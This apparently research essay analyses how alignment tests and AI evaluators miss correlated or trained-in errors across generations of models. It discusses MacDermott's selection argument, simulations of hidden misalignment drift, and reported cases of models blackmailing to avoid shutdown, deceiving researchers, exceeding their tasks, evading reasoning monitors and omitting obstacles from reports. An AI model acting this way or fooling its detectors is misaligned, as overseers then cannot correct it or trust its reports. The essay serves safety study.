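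Something similar could happen to two AI evaluators that developers tune on the same collection of known errors. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the collection includes a particular type of error, and both evaluators learn to catch that type only if it is included. Each evaluator then has a 50% chance of missing it. The chance that both miss it is also 50%, rather than the 25% that multiplication would give.

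According to Popov and Littlewood, if good tests take a lot of work to write but little to run, it may be better to write two sets and run both on each program than to give each program its own set. The programs then become more alike, but also much better.

Another way to check programs is to run two side by side and investigate whenever they disagree. This needs no answer key, so it would be attractive for judging AI systems whose work people can't mark. But if the programs always give the same wrong answer when both fail, they never disagree on those cases, and the shared errors go unnoticed. The testing then improves each program only where the other was already right, so the pair together is no more reliable than before.

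### When each generation inherits errors

So far the number of errors only goes down, but in a chain of AI generations, each system may inherit the errors that survived the last check and acquire some of its own. Suppose that every generation adds 100 new errors, again 90 easy and 10 hard, and that developers check each generation once.

The number of surviving errors settles when each check removes as many as the next generation adds. For a class of errors with miss rate m, of which a new ones arise per generation, the stock S that remains after each check satisfies

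S = m(S + a), so S = am/(1 − m).

This gives 10 easy errors and 90 hard ones, a total of 100. The random-error model, with a miss rate of 0.18 throughout, predicts 22.

Both models give 18 errors after the first generation, so a comparison at that point would show no difference. After the second, the actual number is 27 and the random-error prediction is 21. By the third, the prediction has almost stopped rising, but with ten-week generations the actual number keeps growing for decades, though only slightly towards the end. It is about 69 after ten generations and 89 after twenty.

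Developers would get little warning of this from the evaluator's results. Once the stock of errors has settled, each check finds 90 easy errors and 10 hard ones, the same mix as among new errors. Developers who assumed that the remaining errors had the same mix would expect one in ten to be hard, but nine in ten are.

If the evaluator never detects the hard errors, the stock keeps growing. Each generation adds ten more, so after fifty generations there are 500 hard errors and about ten easy ones. The average miss rate is only slightly higher than before, at 19% instead of 18%, and the random-error model still predicts a stable stock, of 23 errors. If miss rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the stock also grows without limit, but at a slowing rate. It reaches about 200 after ten generations and 350 after fifty, while the random-error model predicts 100.

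Population genetics has a close parallel. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) uses the same equations to describe software testing and natural selection. Mutations keep introducing defects into a species' DNA, and selection removes the most harmful ones quickly and the mildest slowly. Brady and colleagues show that in a stable environment each kind of defect builds up until selection removes it as fast as mutation creates it, so the defects that selection acts on most weakly become the most common. The overall failure rate therefore can't fall below a minimum set by the rate of new mutations, however much further selection occurs. They also point out that a change in the environment can expose defects that selection had not removed because they were harmless before.

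Running the check three times per generation instead of once would reduce the settled stock of errors from 100 to 27, a real improvement even though the random-error model predicts 0.6. A different evaluator could do more. If it found hard errors as easily as the old one finds easy ones, a single check with it would remove 90 of the 100 hard errors present in that generation. The backlog would then build up again unless developers kept using it.

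The result also depends on how many errors each generation inherits. If developers trained each generation afresh and no errors carried over or recurred, 18 errors would survive in each generation, but they would not accumulate. Real chains probably fall somewhere between this case and full inheritance.

### A bound on how often surviving errors cause failures

A bound in Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* is the best mathematical support for the idea that hard-to-find errors may do little harm.

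They consider a program with N faults. People use it for a time t and correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at an average rate λ has a probability e^(−λt) of causing none during that time, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Only then does it survive to cause failures later, so its expected contribution to the failure rate at time t is

λe^(−λt).

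This is small if λ is large, because the fault has almost certainly shown itself and gone. It is also small if λ is small, because the fault rarely does anything. The worst case is in between. The derivative with respect to λ is e^(−λt)(1 − λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t, and the contribution is then 1/(et). No fault can contribute more than that on average, so for the whole program

expected failure rate ≤ N/(et).

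With 100 faults and 1,000 hours of use, the expected rate is at most one failure every 27 hours. After 10,000 hours it is at most one every 272 hours. Calculating this bound requires an estimate of how many faults there were at the start, but no guess about how their failure rates vary. Variation lowers the expected rate, because the program reaches the bound only if every fault has the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates were spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound would be about four times too pessimistic. They later derived a tighter bound in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, based on evidence that failure rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

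The theory fits real software reasonably well. For a telephone exchange system in commercial use, the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the guaranteed minimum, although it dropped when new installations used the equipment in new ways. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini cite data on IBM's operating systems in which a third of the faults discovered would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation, which shows how harmless many surviving faults can be.

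Testing improves reliability slowly. Brady and colleagues argue that a large program's failure rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to testing time, although the chance that any single bug survives falls exponentially. Each tenfold improvement therefore takes about ten times as much testing. Under the worst-case bound, a program with 100 faults would need some 368,000 hours of testing, or 42 years, to guarantee an expected rate below one failure in 10,000 hours. Running many copies at once could supply those hours much sooner, for AI systems as for other software.

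The bound also limits only the expected failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, give the example of a single fault with the worst-case rate of 1/t. In 63% of cases the fault is already gone, and in the other 37% it remains and causes failures at almost three times the bound. These differences tend to average out in a program with many faults, but they would not in a system with one catastrophic flaw.

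For AI systems, the more serious difficulty is that the bound assumes people keep using the system in the same way and recognise every failure.

An error can be rare in testing and common in use. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) describes a small program with two branches of equal length. Testers send it down one branch 99 times in 100, and users then send it down both equally often. The bound on the failure rate rises seventeenfold, because users now rely heavily on code that testers hardly touched. Bishop calculates that if the testers had divided their effort equally, no change in the users' preferences would have raised the bound. This is a reason to test AI systems in unusual situations much more heavily than the present frequency of those situations would justify. Anthropic's thin coverage of very long tasks and groups of AI systems is a weakness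 because both may become much more common.

If people then use the program in the new way for long enough and keep correcting it, the bound falls again. Relying on this process is fine for a telephone exchange, but not for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

The second condition fails if a system can do something wrong without anybody noticing. Bishop and Bloomfield allow for faults that have to cause d failures before anyone identifies and corrects them, and the bound becomes Nd/(et). If people overlook each failure with probability m, a fault causes 1/(1 − m) failures on average by the time somebody recognises one, and this number replaces d. At a miss rate of 90%, the bound is ten times as high, and at 99% it is a hundred times as high. If people never recognise the failure, time in use no longer exposes the error, so there is no bound and the error can cause harm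 often and still survive indefinitely.

So the reassurance is strongest for obvious errors, such as a bug that crashes a program, and weak for a plausible but mistaken safety assessment, which may do damage every time somebody relies on it and never look like a failure.

We must also decide when to start counting t. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that a faulty correction makes little difference in the long run, since the new fault will in time be subject to much the same limit as the old one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini are more cautious about short periods. They point out that a bad correction could make a program arbitrarily worse, so the conservative course is to treat the corrected program as new and count only its own record. Being 99% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 uses would then require about 4,600 uses in a row without a failure. A new generation of AI is usually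 a much bigger change than a correction, so it is hard to justify crediting it with its predecessor's record.

### When a single failure is enough

Correlated failures can make a chain of AI generations safer than the random-error model predicts. For a given average risk, a chain is safest when its failures all occur together, as in the earlier example of fifty generations.

Suppose the average risk of a fatal failure is 10% per generation. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one is 65% if failures are independent, but only 10% if a single circumstance, such as whether the developers' basic method is sound, decides the outcome for every generation.

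In one intermediate case, the method is equally likely to be good, with a 2% risk of failure per generation, or poor, with an 18% risk. The average risk is still 10%, and the chance of at least one failure in ten generations is 52%.

The same mathematics applies to repeated checks and to a series of dangerous generations. If r is the risk per generation and people are unsure of its value, the chance that the chain survives n generations is E[(1 − r)ⁿ], which is never less than (1 − E[r])ⁿ. Variation helps things survive a series of independent trials with the same average odds. It therefore improves everybody's chances of surviving a series of dangerous generations, but it also helps errors get through a series of checks.

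Correlation between failures makes an outcome more likely if several things all have to go wrong, and less likely if only one does. An error must get past all three checks to reach the public, so it is more likely to get through if the checks tend to miss the same errors. A disaster that needs only one bad generation is less likely if bad generations tend to occur together.

This comparison holds only for a given average risk, and developers may well not know the true average. The risk in each generation depends on how many errors have got past the checks, which the random-error model underestimates. Suppose that, in the chain where each generation inherits survivors and adds 100 new errors, every surviving error has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in each generation. Under the random-error model, the chance of disaster over ten generations is 19%. With the true number of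 surviving errors, it is 38%, even if the errors cause disasters independently of one another.

The average will also be too low if developers get it from the evaluator that let the errors through. Suppose their tests put the risk at 2% per generation when it is really 10%. Multiplying gives them an 18% chance of disaster over ten generations. The real figure is 65% if failures are independent, but 10% if they all depend on a single circumstance, in which case the developers' estimate is too high. Underestimating the risk per generation and wrongly assuming independence can partly cancel out, but developers have no reason to expect the two errors to be the same size.

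Another advantage of correlation is that past results help predict future ones. In the example with good and poor methods, nine generations without a failure make it 83% likely that the method is the good one, and the estimated risk for the tenth falls from 10% to under 5%. That inference is sound if failures are impossible to miss. But if a failure means approving a misaligned system that looks fine, nine apparent successes could include a failure in the second generation that every later evaluator has missed.

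## Discarding failed models compared with training against the check

When a model fails an alignment test, its developers can discard it and train another, or they can keep training it until it passes. Both methods end with a model that passes, but the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that they differ in kind. Discarding failures leaves a pass as informative as it was before, whereas training against the test may make a pass uninformative.

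### MacDermott's calculation

MacDermott imagines developers with a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, of which one in ten works. They have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If they tried a hundred ideas, they would expect ten aligned models, nine of which pass, and ninety misaligned ones, nine of which also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. In terms of odds,

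odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | aligned) ÷ P(pass | misaligned),

where P(pass | aligned) is the probability that an aligned model passes. The odds start at 1 to 9, and the test multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or nine, which makes them even.

Developers who discard each failed model and pick another idea at random end up with a random draw from this group of passing models, so the 50% figure applies to them. Only 18 in 100 candidates pass, so they need five or six attempts on average.

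Suppose they instead add a penalty for failing the test to the score that training tries to improve. MacDermott assumes that a tiny change to a misaligned model that fails the test will produce a misaligned model that passes. Training can then improve the score through a small change that leaves the misalignment in place, and the result is a trained-in error. If all hundred candidates end up passing and only ten are aligned, the chance of getting an aligned model is back at 10%. MacDermott calls this 10% a judgement, because nobody can be sure what path training will take, whereas the 50% follows from the set-up.

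He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker. Alice stops passers-by and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". The first person to translate it correctly probably speaks French. Bob advertises on a poster that he is round the corner and will give the money to the first person who says the phrase in French. The first person to read the poster looks up the translation, so Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else in the street.

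Discarding is safer because it can only choose among models that would have existed anyway. Suppose one candidate in a thousand has some unusual form of misalignment that always passes the test. Among the models that pass, about 5.6 in a thousand will have it, and no form can gain more than that, because

share after the test ≤ share before ÷ proportion of candidates that pass.

Training has no such ceiling. It can make common a form of misalignment that no candidate would have had without it.

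The advantage is worth little if too few candidates are aligned to begin with. In MacDermott's pessimistic case, 1% of candidates are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. Passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, which is about a 2% chance. He accepts that this case looks bleak. He was arguing against the view that developers who detect misalignment must either pause AI development, which he considers implausible, or train against the detector, which he considers doomed.

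### What a second test adds

In a chain of AI generations, several evaluators may judge the same model. If the second always agrees with the first, it passes every model the first passed, and a passing model's chance of being aligned stays at 50%. Passing a second evaluator of the same quality whose mistakes are independent of the first's multiplies the odds by nine again and raises the chance to 90%. Passing a third such evaluator raises it to about 99%.

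Partial overlap gives a result in between. Suppose half of the misaligned models that fool the first test also fool the second, while the two tests' mistakes about aligned models remain independent. A model that passes both then has a 64% chance of being aligned.

Several weak tests could also be enough in the pessimistic case, provided their mistakes were independent. Each test a model passes doubles the odds that it is aligned, so it would take seven to raise the probability above 50% and ten to raise it above 90%. But if aligned models passed each test 90% of the time, developers would have to train about 118 candidates to find one that passed all seven. Frontier training runs are too expensive for anyone to do that.

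The figures are better if a trustworthy predecessor builds the new model, as the plan for a chain assumes. Suppose nine in ten candidates are aligned before testing. A candidate that passes the test then has a 98.8% chance of being aligned, and the probability that ten successive generations are all aligned is 88%. If only one in ten is aligned before testing, a candidate that passes has a 50% chance, and the probability for ten generations is about one in a thousand. The test multiplies the odds of alignment by the same amount in both chains, so nearly all the difference comes from how likely the candidates were to be aligned before testing.

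### When training ideas fail together

The calculation treats each new attempt as an independent draw with a one-in-ten chance. One commenter objected that this is unrealistic because alignment may be fairly easy, in which case many ideas will work, or hard, in which case practically none will. Another comment conceded the point but added that some ideas will presumably fail even if alignment is easy, so testing would still help.

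The objection is more damaging than that exchange suggests. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that developers broadly understand the problem, in which case half their ideas work, and otherwise none do. On average, one candidate in ten is still aligned, and if the first candidate passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But developers who keep trying until a candidate passes will eventually get one even if none of their ideas work, so the model they end up with has only an 18% chance of being aligned.

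They can get a more accurate estimate than that average by counting their failures. If the second candidate is the first to pass, the chance is 37%. If it is the third, the chance is 25%, and if it is the tenth, 0.6%. Ten attempts would be alarming in this example because half of all candidates should pass if the developers know what they are doing. A report that a model passed its tests is therefore incomplete unless it includes the number of candidates that failed first.

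A longer reply to MacDermott concludes from this that developers with a good test and several attempts should use the failures to work out which training ideas are bad and drop them, instead of waiting for a lucky pass. This seems right, but it is no longer random sampling, because every time developers change their method in response to a test result, some information about the test gets into the next model.

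### When training on the test pays

The same reply disputes that developers are always better off keeping a test out of training. Training on a test usually makes it less informative, but may also make more of the models aligned, and the reply uses the odds formula above to argue that developers should care about the product of the two. Suppose that without such training, 10% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one. If developers discard the models that fail, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If training on the test raised the proportion of aligned models to 30% but made an aligned model only three times as likely to pass, that chance would be slightly higher, at 56%.

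In MacDermott's example, 81 of a hundred candidates are misaligned and fail the check. If training made all 81 pass by truly aligning 40 and disguising the other 41, it would break even with discarding, since about half of the resulting models would be aligned either way. Training would also take one attempt instead of five or six. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether training repairs more than about half of the failures it removes.

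According to the reply, this depends on what the rest of the training rewards, as well as on MacDermott's assumption that passing and failing models lie close together. If the rest of the training already rewards misaligned models that fail the test ten units more than those that pass, a one-unit bonus for passing will change little. If it rewards both equally, the same bonus could lead a whole group of models to hide their misalignment. If an aligned model is equally close, training might produce that one instead.

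It also matters when developers train on the test. A weak model may be unable to game a test that a strong one could, much as some ways of judging character work on children but not on adults. If a model's values also become harder to change as training goes on, developers might do best to train on the test early, while doing so still pushes the model towards good values, and accept that the test will be useless later. According to the reply, this depends on several unknowns, including how far values do settle.

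Some tests do harm if developers train on them. One example in the reply is rewarding a model for confessing few mistakes. A mostly aligned model with small faults would find this hard, because it would have to lie, whereas a misaligned one could just never confess. Misaligned models would then pass more often than aligned ones, so developers would do better to take the first model they trained than to wait for one that passed.

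Cost is a practical argument for training on the test. The reply assumes that an organisation might discard several $10 billion training runs before giving up on a method. A company that can afford only one run has to care most about whether that run produces an aligned model, and it may have to use even a model that fails.

These replies defeat any general rule against training on a test, but they don't give developers a way to tell whether such training worked. If the proportion of aligned models rises and the test stops distinguishing good models from bad, the scores look the same as if training had merely taught every model to pass. To tell the two outcomes apart, developers need a held-out check, a test they keep out of training and use only to judge the finished system.

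### Degrees of selection

Few real checks are completely held out. MacDermott acknowledges that developers look at which earlier ideas scored well and try similar ones, rather than picking ideas at random until one passes, and that they usually want the highest score they can get. He compares this to how machine learning researchers choose between models using a validation set, which is a set of examples kept out of training. The chosen model can fit the validation set better than it fits other data, but he thinks this overfitting is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to the training data.

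There is a standard measure of how much selection such a choice involves. Suppose developers train n models independently and keep the one with the highest score. Let u be a model's rank among all the models they might have trained, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Picking the best of n makes a model of rank u more likely than a random pick would by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average natural logarithm of that factor, over the models they would actually pick, is

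log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is zero for a single model and grows slowly with the number of models. For comparison, picking at random from the top tenth of models has a strength of log 10, or 2.3.

| Number of models to choose from | Selection strength | As strict as accepting only the top |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 82% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 25% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.27% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 0.00027% |

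MacDermott's test, which 18% of candidates pass, has a strength of 1.71, about the same as picking the best of fourteen. A company choosing among a handful of finished models is near the top of the table. The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is at most n, so picking the best of ten can make a rare kind of flaw at most ten times as common.

Selection adds up faster if each choice builds on the last. Suppose developers make ten variants of a model, keep the best, and repeat the process from that one for ten rounds. They test only a hundred variants, but the selection strength can reach 10 × 1.40, or 14.0, which is more than they would get by picking the best of three million at once. Each round can make a rare flaw ten times as common, so over ten rounds the ceiling gives developers little protection.

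A chain of AI generations has this structure if developers build each system from the one that scored best on the last check. If some models in that chain fool the check better than others and their successors inherit the difference, ten generations of mild selection could come close to the effect of training against the check, much as weeding changed barnyard grass.

The measure doesn't make every method comparable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used it for both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further by this measure for the same benefit or the same damage. The measure is therefore a good guide to how much more selection is involved in picking from a thousand models than from ten, but a poor guide to whether a given amount of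 training is worse than either.

Information about a test can also leak into training unintentionally. According to the reply to MacDermott, internet text may contain examples of the test, and ordinary training already rewards many things somewhat related to alignment. How far a test is held out is therefore also a matter of degree.

### Anthropic's experiment with training on the test

Anthropic has tried both approaches on the same problem. Its earlier research found that AI models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes did terrible things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of scenario, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody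 for a crime. The models had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the scenarios, so they could not have read about them.

The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the test, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did nothing wrong. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning cut the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material cut it to about 1%.

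Training on cases like the test greatly improved results on the test, but it did not reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues used to cover a wider range of behaviour. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios of this kind, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

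This is a milder version of what MacDermott feared, because the models may not have been hiding misalignment. They may well have learned not to blackmail people in situations like the test, which is a real if narrow improvement. But after the training, the test was no longer a useful sign of how a model would behave elsewhere.

Another set of training data supports the other side. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The test is quite different, because the model itself faces the dilemma and can act. Yet this data improved test results as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios did, with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. These results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer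 to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, the rate of misbehaviour on the test was 19%.

They also trained models on documents about those principles and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports a related result for a method called MSM, which teaches a model a written set of values before fine-tuning. Two models taught different values were then fine-tuned on identical data, some of it about cheese preferences, and each generalised according to its own values. With the same method, training on simple conversations could improve behaviour in complex tasks where the model acts on its own.

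So developers can raise the proportion of aligned models and keep the test useful as a check, as long as they train on something sufficiently different from it. Even here the test was not entirely held out, because Kutasov and colleagues went through many versions of their data and the scores influenced which one they recommend. They describe this iteration as one of the most important parts of the work. By the measure above, though, picking the best of even a hundred versions is only a moderate amount of selection, and the wider audit gave them a second check. They still can't rule out situations in which Claude would do serious harm that their tests would miss. Most of their experiments also used the smaller classes of Claude model, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

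### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI combines the two methods. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company changed every stage of training, from the initial data to the grading used in reinforcement learning, to improve alignment. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. How much OpenAI can learn from a pass depends partly on how closely the evaluation resembles the grading.

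On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond the tasks they gave it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

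This is good evidence that an alignment test can stop a release, even when the company has strong commercial reasons to sell the model. It also shows that the tests could still catch serious misbehaviour in a model that had gone through OpenAI's alignment training.

OpenAI released its next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It had strengthened both its alignment training and its thresholds over the summer, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also held back some of the larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra while it made the training environment more secure, and restarted one of them on 28 August. The dates alone don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra came from that run. Better alignment training should produce more candidates that are aligned, and a higher threshold should reject more of those that aren't, so the two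 changes should work well together if the training doesn't teach models to pass the tests.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) discusses its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

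OpenAI made one of the changes because testing showed that the new models were easier to trick into helping with dangerous requests. It adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse, and Mowshowitz says this solved part of the problem. The change is a small example of repairing a model that did badly on a test instead of discarding it.

Mowshowitz expects alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground on alignment. The scores alone can't establish that, because equally well-aligned models would also score similarly. But the increase in evaluation awareness makes his reading harder to dismiss. Even if a test is kept out of training, so that training can't shape a model to pass it, a capable model could still recognise the test.

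Those findings compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much it improved on GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved. They are also consistent with GPT-6.2 Astra being either a new candidate or the shelved model with further training. To judge how far to trust the new model's results, an outsider would need to know whether the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed played any part in training its successor, and how many other candidates failed before one passed.

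## Simulations of selection over many generations

The earlier calculation for inherited errors assumed that every generation adds the same mix of new errors. That mix could change, because each generation is built from the systems that passed the previous check. Researchers have used simulations to see how far this selection pushes a population towards errors that its evaluator misses, and a few have run similar loops on real models.

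### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Clymer, who defends the chain of small steps, has also described a way it could fail. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (November 2025), Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis: when developers' measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable, an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment throughout.

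Their example is an AI agent that needs a long-term memory to do months of research. As its memories accumulate, its values shift. At first the changes are obvious and developers train them away. Later agents hide their new values, so developers turn to lie detectors and adjust the training until the detectors stop detecting lies. The corrected agents keep accumulating memories and eventually drift again. But developers never remove the agents whose misalignment escapes the detectors, so undetectable misalignment becomes more common over time.

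Clymer and colleagues built two small models of how this might happen. In the first, developers eliminate agents that fail a check, and in the second, they train a single system against the check.

### A population of 10,000 agents

Each of the 10,000 simulated agents starts out aligned, has its own probability of drifting into misalignment at each step, and is either detectable or undetectable. At every step, some aligned agents drift, and developers eliminate the misaligned agents they can detect. New aligned agents replace them, with drift probabilities and detectability drawn from the current population.

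The aligned share falls with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it drops about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Clymer and colleagues found this decline surprisingly slow. It is slow because agents prone to drifting mostly do so early and get caught, so developers unintentionally select for the steadier ones.

A simple case shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose drift probabilities start out evenly spread between 0 and 1. After t steps, the agents that have not yet drifted have an average probability of

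1/(t + 2)

of drifting at the next step. That is one in twelve after ten steps and about one in a hundred after a hundred steps. Risks that shrink like this add up to a logarithm. It can only be an approximation, since a logarithm grows without limit and the aligned share can't fall below zero.

The pace depends heavily on how many very stable agents there are at the start. If no agent had a drift probability below 10%, selection could never bring the average below 10%. When Clymer and colleagues tried a different starting distribution, agents' stability improved more slowly, and much more misalignment built up before the drift levelled off. They concluded that drift could be too slow to matter or very fast.

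The simulation's rules guarantee that hidden misalignment accumulates, so its results aren't evidence of whether this would happen in real AI systems. Once an undetectable agent becomes misaligned, it can never be caught or become aligned again, and the detector never improves. New agents also inherit their detectability from existing ones, so undetectability spreads, much as the rice-like form of barnyard grass did.

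### When correction weakens the detector

The second model has only four adjustable numbers: the system's capability, its alignment, the detector's bias and the detector's variance. The detector reports

min(1, (alignment + bias) × noise),

where 1 means fully aligned and the noise averages 1. Training rewards capability and a high reading, and now and then a small random push lowers the true alignment.

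The detector's reading adds alignment and bias together, so training can raise it equally well through either. Ignoring noise, suppose a push lowers alignment from 100% to 98%, and training restores the reading by adding one percentage point to alignment and one to bias. The reading is 100% again, but true alignment is 99%. After fifty such pushes, true alignment is 50%, while the reading is still 100%. Clymer and colleagues compare this to hammering a nail into a box on a slippery surface, where each blow drives the nail in but also knocks the box further away.

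Noise makes the detector biased even if nothing pushes the system towards misalignment. The detector sometimes underrates a perfectly aligned system, and training then inflates the detector's future readings.

These results change if fooling the detector makes the system worse at its work. A lie detector might rely on internal representations that the system also uses to write code, for example, so distorting them would make its code worse. When Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty for bias, alignment no longer fell to zero. Their formula implies that, without noise and with a constant penalty per unit of bias, the system stays aligned if the penalty is larger than the average push towards misalignment. One commenter concluded that developers should look for detectors that a system can evade only by becoming less capable.

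This clearly shows how a trained-in error can develop without any intention to deceive. But the even split between real and apparent improvement comes from how the formula adds alignment and bias. In a real system, fixing the alignment might be much easier or much harder than fooling the detector.

### Is hidden misalignment easier to reach than alignment?

The hypothesis starts from the idea that alignment is a very specific state, which random changes will tend to disturb. Clymer and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. Hidden misalignment is also a very specific state, since the system must have the wrong goals and still pass every check. Random changes might equally well make the system aligned again or make its misalignment visible.

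This objection could greatly weaken the result of the population model. Let h be the chance per step that an aligned agent becomes covertly misaligned. Let k be the chance that a covertly misaligned agent returns to alignment or gives itself away, in which case developers replace it with an aligned one. If these chances stay the same, the covertly misaligned share settles at

h/(h + k).

With h at 1% and k at 9%, it settles at 10%. In the population model k is zero, so the share keeps rising.

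Clymer and colleagues consider what they call the counting argument for why drift might favour hidden misalignment. It starts from the idea that many more goals are compatible with covert misalignment than with alignment. They say this would produce drift only if three things are true. First, among all the possible settings of a model's parameters, covertly misaligned ones must greatly outnumber aligned ones that perform as well. Second, training must be able to move from one kind to the other without passing through settings that perform much worse. Third, long training must tend to end in the larger group, wherever it began. They knew of no experiments that had tested these claims. The second is false if fooling a detector always damages performance.

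They did run a quick test of a simpler claim, that systems become misaligned if nobody selects for alignment. They trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on ordinary instruction-following data that neither rewarded nor penalised alignment, then gave it dilemmas in which it had to choose between obeying the law and protecting itself. In one, an AI advising on a law that would require off-switches could exaggerate the technical difficulties. The model hardly drifted. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, misalignment rose and then fell again, which doesn't fit steady drift either. The experiment didn't include selection by a fixed check, which is the part of the hypothesis that matters most for a chain of evaluators.

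Other evidence is mixed. Clymer and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data removed safety training, and in which training against lie detectors made the detectors less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training for honesty or harmlessness, and its written reasoning still seemed mostly benign. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents, and guess that it will be either inaccurate or unproblematic for later ones. They leave the question open because more capable systems may be better at hiding misalignment, and longer memories may give them more chances to drift.

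That judgement seems fair, but there is reason to think errors aren't random even if the hypothesis is wrong, since they can also come from flawed training data or badly chosen rewards.

### Beliefs that score well and do harm

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) describes a second simulation, which treats each model as a collection of beliefs that influence its behaviour instead of dividing agents into aligned and misaligned. Each belief has a score for how well it does on an alignment test and a true value for how much good or harm it does. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its score is above zero but its value is negative. These beliefs are filtered errors because no intent is involved.

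In the simplest version, scores and values follow bell curves with correlation ρ. Before any selection, the share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

Geometrically, two such quantities behave like a random point's positions along two directions with an angle of arccos(ρ) between them. The chance that the point's position is positive along the first direction and negative along the second is that angle divided by a full turn, 2π, which equals the expression above.

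If the test is unrelated to true value, 25% of beliefs are deceptive. The share is 17% when the correlation between the test and true value (ρ) is 0.5, and still 10% when ρ is 0.8, a strong correlation by most standards. Even at 0.99, it is about 2%.

Models with higher scores are then more likely to be copied into the next generation. In the simplest simulation, final scores averaged between 0.39 and 0.43 whatever the correlation ρ. But the average true value was about zero when ρ was 0, and 0.40 when ρ was 1. So developers who saw only the scores could have learned almost nothing about whether the test was perfect or worthless.

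Eicher also tried a version with three clusters of beliefs. Benign beliefs score well and do good, neutral beliefs average slightly above zero in both score and benefit, and deceptive beliefs score as well as benign ones but do harm. Selection favours the benign and deceptive clusters equally over the neutral one. When a tenth of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32%.

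The final figure counts harmful, high-scoring beliefs from every cluster, so that isn't quite a threefold increase. The neutral cluster's average value is so close to zero that many of its beliefs may have been harmful from the start. When the deceptive cluster supplied half the beliefs, the final share was 55%, a much smaller rise.

Adding mutation, which randomly replaces beliefs with new ones, increased the variety of beliefs available for selection. Under the strongest selection in that comparison, average scores reached 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation. True value was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection.

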